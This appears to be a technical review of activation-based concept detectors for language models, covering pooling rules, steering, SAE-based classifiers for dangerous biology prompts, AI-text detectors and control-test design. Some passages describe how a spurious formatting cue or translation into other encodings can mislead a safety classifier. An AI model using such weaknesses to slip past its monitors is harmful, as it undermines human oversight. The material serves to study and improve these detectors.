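Suppose a text has eight tokens with a score of 0, one with a score of 1 and one with a score of 2, and that λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. After one step the scores are 0.30, 1.57 and 2.97, so the gap between the lower two has grown from 1 to 1.27 and the gap between the upper two from 1 to 1.39. Upper gaps grow faster whenever the attention-weighted scores have a positive skew, meaning that a few lie far above the others. If the process continued for many layers, attention would concentrate on the most extreme tokens, all high-scoring tokens would receive nearly the same addition, and their relative differences would shrink. Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models have too few layers for this to happen.

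In the derivation, a stray token with an early lead gains in the same way as a token that expresses the concept. The derivation also allows a concept to stay evenly spread across a text. If all the tokens of a polite letter have the same score, V is zero and no gap opens. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how the initial asymmetry arises. The theory therefore supports max aggregation for concepts that are already uneven in the early layers, but has little bearing on evenly spread ones.

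They also report that most photographs with a given material contain at least one image patch that scores above 98% of the patches from photographs without it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the other 2% of those patches score that high too. A typical photograph is divided into several hundred patches, so even one without the material has some of these high-scoring patches. The F1 scores are better evidence because they measure how well a threshold separates whole samples.

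### PoolBench

Agarwal's PoolBench addresses the narrower question of which of 19 pooling rules best represents a passage. It tests them on 17 concepts and three models, using 37,693 passages from 20 public datasets. Nearly all the passages are 300 to 500 tokens long. PoolBench fits a separate direction for each rule. The table gives the AUROC of some of the rules, averaged over concepts and models.

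| Pooling rule | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical (average of four chunk averages) | 0.7799 |
| Average weighted by the model's own attention | 0.7702 |
| Mean | 0.7700 |
| Random token | 0.7649 |
| Last token | 0.7640 |
| Coordinate-wise maximum | 0.7475 |
| Summary token | 0.6633 |
| First token | 0.5018 |

PoolBench takes the maximum separately for each coordinate, so it doesn't test max aggregation. Its low score for the maximum therefore doesn't contradict Goldberg and colleagues.

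The winning rule, hierarchical pooling, cuts a passage into four chunks of roughly equal length, averages each and then averages the results. If the chunks are exactly equal, this gives the same vector as the mean over all tokens. A passage of 401 tokens has three chunks of 101 and one of 98, so tokens in the last chunk get about 3% more weight than the others. Two such similar vectors should give almost the same AUROC, yet the hierarchical rule leads the mean by 0.0099. On Llama 3.1 8B, 57% of its lead comes from three concepts (conditionality, causation and hedging) on which both rules score below 0.5 and the hierarchical rule scores closer to chance.

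Other results suggest that the code doesn't always match the printed definitions. The first token and the summary token have the same formula but score 0.50 and 0.66. In these models the first token is a fixed marker that can't depend on the passage, so it should score 0.50, and the 0.66 must come from something else. Agarwal reports that a parser error turned a rule based on grammatical dependencies into plain mean pooling on every passage. The random-token rule may be averaging several tokens, because its scores are so close to the mean's (0.877 against 0.878 for film-review sentiment on Llama).

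Agarwal reports 77 significant differences among the 171 pairs of rules, using a test that requires average ranks to differ by about 8.1 places. Only 15 pairs in the published list of ranks differ by that much, perhaps because the list covers all 17 concepts and the test covers only 11. The hierarchical rule and the last token differ by just enough to meet the threshold, but the hierarchical rule and the mean differ by much less.

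PoolBench also reports that the hierarchical rule beats the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 on each of six moderately difficult concepts in every model. Its detailed results for Llama contradict this: the last token scores higher on film-review sentiment (0.934 against 0.898) and conditionality (0.693 against 0.492), and nearly ties on frustration. PoolBench is a single-author preprint, and it would benefit from an independent rerun before anyone relies on small differences between its leading rules. The method used to fit the direction made a much larger difference than the pooling rule. Averaged over all the pooling rules, difference in means scored 0.737, while another fitting method, RepE, scored 0.591.

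At least four concepts score clearly below chance: causation (0.389), hedging (0.405), contrast (0.408) and legal formality (0.412). With 700 passages per class, guessing should score within about 0.03 of 0.50, so noise does not explain these scores. For all four, Agarwal made the negatives by rewriting the positive passages without the relevant words. If the cross-validation split separated these pairs, a test passage containing "because" would have a near-copy among the negative training examples. The fitted direction would then point away from both, giving the test passage a low score.

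Agarwal instead concludes that the models' activations represent these concepts poorly and that no pooling rule could help much. This is hard to accept for causation, because the negatives lack the causal connectives that the positives contain. A keyword search should therefore separate the two almost perfectly. Max aggregation with a vector for those connectives might also separate them, but PoolBench didn't test it.

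### Steering with pooled directions

Agarwal also tested whether a direction that detects a concept can make a model express it. In *steering*, a researcher adds a multiple of the concept vector to the activations while the model writes. A separate classifier then counts the words in the output that express the concept, and the measure is

(count with steering − count without steering) / total number of tokens

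Most steering effects, averaged over the three models, were within 0.05 of zero. Pooling rules usually differed by 0.005 to 0.015, which Agarwal considers barely distinguishable from noise. The rule weighted by the model's own attention ranked third in detection but had almost no effect in steering, or a slightly negative one. Uniform averaging had the most consistent effects. On Llama, the mean-pooled direction for bureaucratic language separated the passages perfectly, but steering with it lowered the measured share of bureaucratic language by 0.095.

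To check for side effects, Agarwal divided the change in a related concept by the change in the intended one. Only four concepts (narrative, planning, bureaucratic language and deference) changed enough for this ratio to be meaningful. For these, the related concept usually changed about as much as the intended one, or less.

Agarwal attributes the weak steering to a fundamental limit in how the models represent concepts. In Llama, the choice of layer could also explain it. The results are for the layer selected for detection, which in Llama is the last one. A vector added there can shift the probabilities of the next word, but no later layer can process the change. The other two models used layers further from the end and also showed little effect, so this can't be the whole explanation. Even so, a high AUROC for a pooled vector evidently doesn't guarantee control over the output.

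### Single sentences about companies

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* compares pooling rules on much shorter texts. It uses 2,000 sentences from company reports and news for each of three topics: environmental, social and governance matters. In each set, 27% to 40% of the sentences are positive. The researchers trained a probe on nearly every layer of four language models and combined the layers with a second classifier.

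No pooling rule was best on all three topics. The last token was best for environmental sentences, and the coordinate-wise maximum was best for social and governance sentences. The differences can be tiny, as on governance, where the best probe used the maximum on Llama 3.1 8B and reached an accuracy of 0.864, while the last token on the same model reached 0.860. The table compares the best probe with other methods.

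| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier fine-tuned for the topic | 0.957 | 0.934 | 0.897 |
| Best probe | 0.951 | 0.922 | 0.864 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B with logistic regression | 0.943 | 0.925 | 0.836 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.883 | 0.865 | 0.856 |
| Best answer from a model | 0.930 | 0.836 | 0.842 |

The purpose-built embedding model roughly matches the probes on the first two topics. The comparison slightly favors the probes, because the table shows their best result across several models and pooling rules, while there is only one embedding model.

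The last token probably did well because, unlike in the other comparisons, the researchers put each sentence into a prompt. The prompt usually defined the topic and asked whether the sentence addressed it, so the last token came just before the model's answer. In a separate test on governance, last-token probes on three models had accuracies of 0.826 to 0.834 with bare sentences and 0.858 to 0.878 with the best prompt. The wording changed the last-token probe's accuracy by 3.2 to 4.8 points, but the mean-pooled probe's by only 0.6 to 2.4 points. A question can thus make the last token a better summary of one concept, but the probe's accuracy then depends more on phrasing.

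The study also tested whether the scores reflect how much of a text concerns the topic. It used paragraphs of ten sentences, k of them on the topic, and measured the rank correlation between k and the score. The correlation ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for the mean-pooled probe over the twelve combinations of model and topic. It ranged from 0.61 to 0.89 for the probe with the pooling rule that was most accurate on single sentences, often the last token or the maximum. The best rule for detecting a topic is therefore not necessarily the best for measuring how much of a text concerns it.

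### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict arises because "max pooling" has two meanings. That doesn't explain why Goldberg and colleagues found that the maximum beat the mean while McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean generally beat the maximum, since both groups took the maximum of token scores.

The two studies' concepts differ in where the evidence lies. Goldberg and colleagues' labels mark stretches of text, and in GoEmotions they surrounded the emotional stretch with neutral sentences. In McKenzie and colleagues' conversations, the stakes often depend on the overall situation. PoolBench could have helped show whether this difference matters, because it includes both diffuse concepts, such as academic tone, and local ones, such as hedging and causation, which depend on a few words. But every rule failed on most of the local concepts, so the average mainly reflects how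 well the rules detect diffuse ones.

The labels differ too. Datasets that mark in-concept tokens let a researcher fit a concept vector to exactly those tokens, which is what max aggregation needs. McKenzie and colleagues had labels only for whole conversations. Max aggregation may have done worse in their study because conversation-level labels make its vector harder to learn, even if the best evidence was in a few tokens.

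Text length explains less of the disagreement. The mean did well for McKenzie and colleagues even though some of their conversations were much longer than PoolBench's passages, and the last token and the maximum had no advantage on those shorter passages. Dilution also depends on how widely the concept is spread through the text, so length isn't a separate explanation. Length may still explain why the pooling rules performed so similarly on single sentences about companies, which contain little unrelated text to cause dilution.

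The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose 10% of the texts contain a concept. Detector A scores half of these above all other texts but can't distinguish the other half from texts without the concept. Its AUROC is 0.75, and its best F1 is 0.67. Detector B moderately raises the scores of all texts with the concept, so the scores of the two groups follow overlapping normal distributions. Its AUROC is 0.85, but its best F1 is only about 0.47. Max aggregation could resemble A if some texts contain an unmistakable token, and mean aggregation could resemble B.

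Such a reversal occurred on the governance sentences, where the embedding model had the highest AUROC (0.918) but a lower accuracy than weighted word counts, whose AUROC was 0.894. Goldberg and colleagues report F1, while McKenzie and colleagues rank their rules by AUROC, so their disagreement could come partly from using different measures.

How widely the concept is spread across the text seems the most likely main cause, since it predicts the direction of both results. The kind of label is the next most likely cause, but its effect is hard to separate from that of spread in the existing data, because annotators can mark tokens only when they can locate the concept in the text.

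### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better test would vary these factors one at a time. To study the spread of the evidence, researchers could write each text in two versions that express the same concept, for example one with a single angry outburst and one with milder anger throughout. Both versions need the same length and subject, and each needs a calm counterpart. Repeating the test with texts of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens would show how the results change as the outburst takes up a smaller share of the text.

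The comparison should include the maximum, the mean and learned attention over token scores, as well as the last token, the coordinate-wise maximum and an embedding model. Each method needs its own layer and a direction fitted for its own rule. The maximum and the mean each need one detector trained on token labels and another trained on text labels. All versions of a text should stay in the same fold, because splitting them across folds may have affected PoolBench. A classifier trained on word counts would show how much can be detected from vocabulary alone.

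The researchers would then report AUROC, recall at a 1% false positive rate, and F1 with 50%, 10% and 1% of texts positive, all from the same scores. If the spread of the evidence is the main cause, the maximum token score should work better on texts with outbursts and the mean on texts that are mildly angry throughout, regardless of the labels and measure. If the labels are the main cause, training on token labels should improve the maximum's results on both kinds of text. If the ranking changes only between AUROC and F1, that would suggest the measure is the main cause. Learned attention should do well in all of these tests if its training texts include both kinds, and a failure would suggest that its extra weights are hard to learn.

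### What each approach costs

When people want to search an archive for concepts that nobody has specified yet, the choice of detector depends on storage as well as accuracy. The next table assumes 4,608 numbers per activation, as in Gemma 2 27B, two bytes per number, one layer, and texts of 500 tokens in 20 sentences.

| What the archive stores | One text | A million texts | Work to score a new concept |
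|---|---|---|---|
| Every token's activation | 4.6 MB | 4.6 TB | 500 dot products per text |
| One average per sentence | 184 kB | 184 GB | 20 dot products per text |
| One pooled vector | 9.2 kB | 9.2 GB | 1 dot product per text |
| Maximum scores for 100 known concepts | 200 bytes | 200 MB | Running the model again |

Searching pooled vectors takes far less compute than searching token activations, but only if the same vector serves every concept. A vector can't be reused this way if the prompt or instruction names the concept, as it did for both the probes and the embedding model in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*. Each new concept then requires running the model on every text again. For a fixed list of concepts, max aggregation needs the least storage, because the detector can discard each activation after scoring it.

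Running the language model usually takes more compute than running the detector. In PoolBench, extracting activations took about 18 hours on H100 processors, and training and testing all the detectors took about 4. If the detector monitors a model that is already processing the text, computing token scores adds very little work, whereas a separate embedding model has to process the text again.

Labeling whole texts takes less work than labeling individual tokens, which requires annotators to read more closely and agree on where a concept begins and ends. A probe on pooled vectors needs only text labels. On the company sentences, probes trained on 100 labels matched or beat the model's own answers in eight of twelve combinations of model and topic, and probes trained on 250 did so in eleven. Max aggregation can also learn from text labels, but less reliably.

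The approaches also differ in how well a reviewer can trace a score to particular tokens. Max aggregation identifies a single token, though that token can be a comma near the relevant words. With mean pooling and a linear score, each token contributes (zᵢ · v)/n, and the contributions add up exactly to the score, but in a long text hundreds of small ones may matter equally. Coordinate-wise max pooling allows a similar calculation because each dimension's value comes from an identifiable token, but those tokens may each supply only a few dimensions and have little meaning on their own. A last-token probe or an embedding model gives no such breakdown, so a reviewer needs a separate method that removes or changes parts of the text and measures the effect.

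Storing one average per sentence is a practical compromise for archives. A short threat is then averaged with about 25 tokens instead of 500, and a reviewer can read the highest-scoring sentence. If the model processed the whole text before averaging, the sentence vectors also retain context from earlier sentences.

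## What a positive detection does and does not show

A reviewer who reads the highest-scoring sentence of a flagged text may find the concept there, or only something that often accompanied the concept in the training texts.

### Four claims

Suppose that a detector for dangerous requests flags a prompt. People may take this as support for four different claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
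|---|---|
| The text contains a cue that went with the concept in the training data | Accuracy on new texts from the same source |
| The text contains the concept | Accuracy on texts that have the cue without the concept, or the concept without the cue |
| The model represents the concept | Better detection from activations than from words alone, across different ways of expressing the concept |
| The model uses the concept | A change in the model's output when a researcher changes the representation |

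A high score on an ordinary test set is evidence only that the detector responds to a cue that tends to occur with the concept, because the test texts usually contain the same cues as the training texts.

The last two claims are about the model, so they can be true even when the detection is wrong about the text. A model might represent a question about strategy in a war game as a dangerous request. The detector would then identify the model's state correctly but still raise a false alarm.

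A probe can detect a concept from a model's activations even if the model did not compute that concept. The activations also contain information about individual words, and a large enough probe can compute the concept from those. A linear probe on the model's input embeddings is a useful baseline, since with mean aggregation it is a bag-of-words classifier. If the same kind of probe does much better at a middle layer, the layers in between have computed something that helps detect the concept.

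To test whether the model uses a direction v, a researcher can remove it from each activation z while the model runs:

z′ = z − ((z · v) / (v · v)) v

Removing the component along v from an activation leaves it with a score of zero for v. If the model then refuses fewer dangerous requests, and removing random directions has no such effect, its refusals depended on something along v. A null result is weaker evidence, because other directions may carry the same information. Detection alone cannot show whether the model's output depends on a direction, since Agarwal found directions that separated texts very well but hardly changed what the model wrote.

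### A formatting cue in harmless prompts

Bricken and colleagues found a misleading cue in their classifiers for prompts about biological weapons. One SAE feature had a large negative weight, so the classifier treated it as evidence that a prompt was harmless. The researchers looked at examples that activated the classifier's most important features and saw that this one fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italics for headers, which have no bearing on whether a request is dangerous.

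They then counted how often the feature fired in each dataset. In three synthetic datasets it fired in 10–15% of the examples, and a strong majority of these were harmless. The classifier had therefore learned a real pattern in its training data. If 80% of the examples with such instructions were harmless and both classes were equally common, the instructions alone would lower the odds that a prompt is harmful from 1:1 to 1:4.

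When the researchers removed the feature and retrained the classifier, performance fell on several synthetic datasets but stayed about the same on prompts written by people.

The classifier on raw activations relied on the same cue, but its weights were much harder to interpret. Examples for its most heavily weighted dimensions pointed to phrases of thanks, which had far less influence on its predictions. People who know about a cue like this can also use it to mislead a detector.

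An auditor can't read through thousands of features, so they need a way to choose among them. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that ranks features by the classifier's errors. For each feature, it takes the texts on which the feature fires and calculates how many the classifier gets wrong. A user can also search for one kind of mistake, such as technology articles that a news classifier labels as business.

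Some of the five PhD students who tried SAEfarer found features with high error rates where the classifier's mistakes seemed reasonable. They needed the full articles to tell whether the classifier or the label was wrong. Ranking features by errors can also miss a cue like academic formatting, which made the classifier more accurate on the data it came from. An auditor should also inspect the features with the largest weights.

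### When a cue is part of the concept

Formatting may be real evidence that a language model wrote a text. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish human peer reviews for two machine-learning conferences from reviews by GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. The classifiers trained on SAE features had F1 scores of at least 99.8%. A baseline using only surface properties, such as punctuation, function words and parts of speech, scored 99.6% for GPT-4o and 99.4% for Llama.

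Inspecting the features showed why the task was so easy. The table lists four of the most predictive features and the number of reviews in which each fired.

| Description of the feature | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headers | 11 | 54,293 |
| Opening square brackets in lists or strings | 7 | 22,541 |
| The word "see" as a pointer to another passage | 42,744 | 755 |
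| A closing parenthesis followed by a full stop or similar mark | 45,779 | 30 |

Academic formatting doesn't make a request dangerous, but punctuation habits can be part of how a model writes. Dugan and colleagues argue that a quirk could be legitimate evidence of AI authorship if AI-written texts show it consistently across contexts. The double colons may not meet that standard. If they come from the prompt that produced these reviews, a different prompt would remove them.

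The audit also depends on accurate descriptions. Suppose a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello". A language model may describe the feature as firing on "Tom", and a check on the same data won't show that this description is too broad. In an informal test with search patterns, Dugan and colleagues found that about half of the descriptions matched their features almost perfectly, while the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

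### Translated and re-encoded text

Translation removes the English words that a detector may depend on. In a preliminary 2024 test, Bricken and colleagues used a version of one synthetic dataset in several languages and encodings, including Korean, Hebrew and base64. The classifier on SAE features reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations, a larger gap than on the original texts.

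In one example, the raw-activation classifier changed its label for a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia when the question was written in text-message shorthand. The feature classifier labeled both versions harmless.

These results make it unlikely that the classifiers merely matched English keywords, but they don't rule out the formatting cue, because a request for 2,000 words keeps its meaning when translated into Korean. The formatting feature fired on the translated dataset, and removing it lowered performance there too.

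In later work, Kantamneni and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar texts mostly favoured raw activations, while Dugan and colleagues' results look more favourable to SAEs. Dugan's group trained detectors of AI-written text on the large COLING collection, then tested them on texts from the same source and on three test sets that differed from it. The table shows AUROC in percent.

| Detector | Same source | COLING, development test | COLING, final test | RAID |
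|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned for the task | 99.8 | 92.5 | 85.6 | 93.6 |
| SAE features of the original Gemma 2 2B | 97.1 | 96.2 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| SAE features of the fine-tuned model | 99.5 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 91.7 |

SAE features outperformed the fine-tuned detector on unfamiliar texts only when the features came from the original model, so fine-tuning is a likely cause of the weaker generalisation. A dense probe on the original model's activations might have done as well as the SAE features, but the main comparison does not include one.

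### Why the signal can move

Hollowell's emotion vectors often scored highest on punctuation and other empty tokens. This may be because attention heads copy information forwards, so a full stop can receive a signal from the words before it.

Suppose three insulting words each have a token score of 2 and the full stop after them has a score of 0. In each of two layers, an attention head adds the average score of the three words to the full stop, while the words' scores stay the same. The full stop then has a score of 4, twice that of any insulting word. Max aggregation correctly flags the sentence but locates the insult at the full stop. A model might collect information this way because the end of a sentence is a useful place to summarise that sentence before predicting the next one.

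Goldberg and colleagues allow for such leakage in their measurements. When they collect scores for tokens outside a concept, they leave out every text that contains the concept, since attention may have carried the signal to unlabelled tokens in that text. They also check the positions of the *extreme tokens*, those that score at or above the detector's threshold, and find no clear preference for the beginning, middle or end of a text. That check can't detect a shift of one or two tokens, such as from a word to the comma after it.

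The context also matters when people test a feature by hand. Kerrigan and colleagues report that copying a short snippet into their tool may not reproduce the feature's original activity, because tokens outside the snippet can affect that activity. Their example classifier is based on BERT, which uses context from both directions, so those tokens could come before or after the snippet.

### Tracing the score back to the text

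A map of token scores shows where the signal ended up, but the signal may have come from other tokens if the model moved information between positions. *Attribution methods* estimate how much each part of the input contributes to a result. LIME, for example, changes parts of the input many times and fits a simple model to the effects.

These methods need a target. The usual choice is the concept vector, but it comes from many samples and may include things that merely accompany the concept. Goldberg and colleagues call the extreme tokens *SuperActivators* and use them to build a separate target for each sample:

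1. Find every token whose score is at or above the detector's threshold t.
2. Average the activations of these tokens. The result, μ, is the local target.
3. Use an attribution method to estimate how much each token contributes to the average cosine similarity between the sample's activations and μ.

In one photograph, the LIME map for *person* highlighted jars and pans when it was based on the concept vector, but concentrated on the person when it was based on the local target.

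Goldberg and colleagues compared the maps from nine attribution methods with human labels. The next table shows F1 for linear probes on Llama 3.2 11B Vision, tested on photographs (COCO) and student essays (PERSUADE).

| Map | COCO | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution to the concept vector, average of nine methods | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Attribution to the local target, average of nine methods | 0.43 | 0.37 |
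| Attribution to the local target, best method | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Token scores without attribution | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The local target matched or beat the concept vector with every method on both datasets. The gains were modest, and on PERSUADE many were no larger than the standard errors of 0.02 to 0.08. The nine comparisons also share the same samples and concept vectors, so they are not independent.

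On COCO, the plain token scores located concepts better than any attribution map. On five of the eight datasets, the best map with a local target beat the token scores, but this comparison favours attribution because it uses the best of nine methods. No approach in the table located the argumentative passages in PERSUADE well.

The evaluation includes only samples that contain the concept and have at least one extreme token, so it doesn't show what the maps look like for false alarms. If a formatting instruction pushes a token over the threshold, the local target will represent that token, and the map may look convincing even though it highlights the formatting.

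Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether the maps identify the tokens that produce the similarity to the target, by adding or removing the most important tokens first and measuring how the similarity changed. The local target did better on all eight datasets. This supports using the maps to explain the score, but it doesn't show that the model uses the concept when it writes.

### Control tests

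A careful study would vary the concept and its telltale words separately. For a detector of the writer's own anger, the test texts could look like this:

| | Telltale word | No telltale word |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | "I'm furious that you cancelled again." | "You cancelled again. Don't bother calling." |
| No anger | "I'm not furious that you cancelled." | "You cancelled, and that's fine." |

A keyword detector flags the texts in the left column, while an anger detector flags those in the top row. Ordinary test sets consist mostly of top-left and bottom-right texts, which both detectors classify correctly.

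*Matched rewrites* change the concept and keep everything else as similar as possible, including subject, length and formatting. Agarwal, for example, allowed the two versions to differ by at most 25 tokens. If a rewrite also removes marker words, a keyword search can tell the versions apart, so the study also needs rewrites that remove the concept but keep the words, and others that remove the words but keep the concept.

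Rewriting a text to remove one concept often changes other properties too. Dugan and colleagues had a language model remove one described property at a time from human and AI-written documents. For SAE features of the fine-tuned model on COLING, the intended feature changed by 0.25 on a normalised scale and the other features by 0.22. Among features with accurate descriptions, the changes were 0.63 and 0.27. Researchers should therefore check what else changed before attributing a lower score to the missing concept.

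The two versions should also fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If the threshold is 3 and the scores are 5 for the original and 4 for the rewrite, the detector ranks the pair correctly but flags both texts. Reporting only the ranking would hide this failure.

Researchers should report results for negated and quoted mentions separately, because these mentions may be too rare to affect an overall average much. If they make up 2% of the texts without the concept and the detector flags all of them, they add only two percentage points to the false positive rate. Researchers must also decide in advance whether, for example, a quoted threat counts as a threat. Otherwise they can't tell a detector's mistake from a disagreement about the label.

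The study also needs a *keyword baseline* trained on the same texts as the detector. Even if the baseline performs as well as the detector, the two may succeed for different reasons, so the texts on which they disagree are the most informative. If formatting could reveal the concept, the baseline should also include punctuation and layout, since these were enough to identify almost all the AI-written peer reviews.

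Finally, the study should leave whole sources out of training, for example by training on emails and testing on forum posts. A random split puts the same sources, and often the same cues, in both sets. If the training texts are synthetic, the test sources should include texts written by people, because Bricken and colleagues' formatting cue was useful only on synthetic prompts. The threshold should stay fixed in the first test on each source, as it would in use. If the detector fails on a source, choosing a new threshold on separate labelled texts from that source can show whether the scores only shifted or whether they no longer separate texts with the concept from texts without it.
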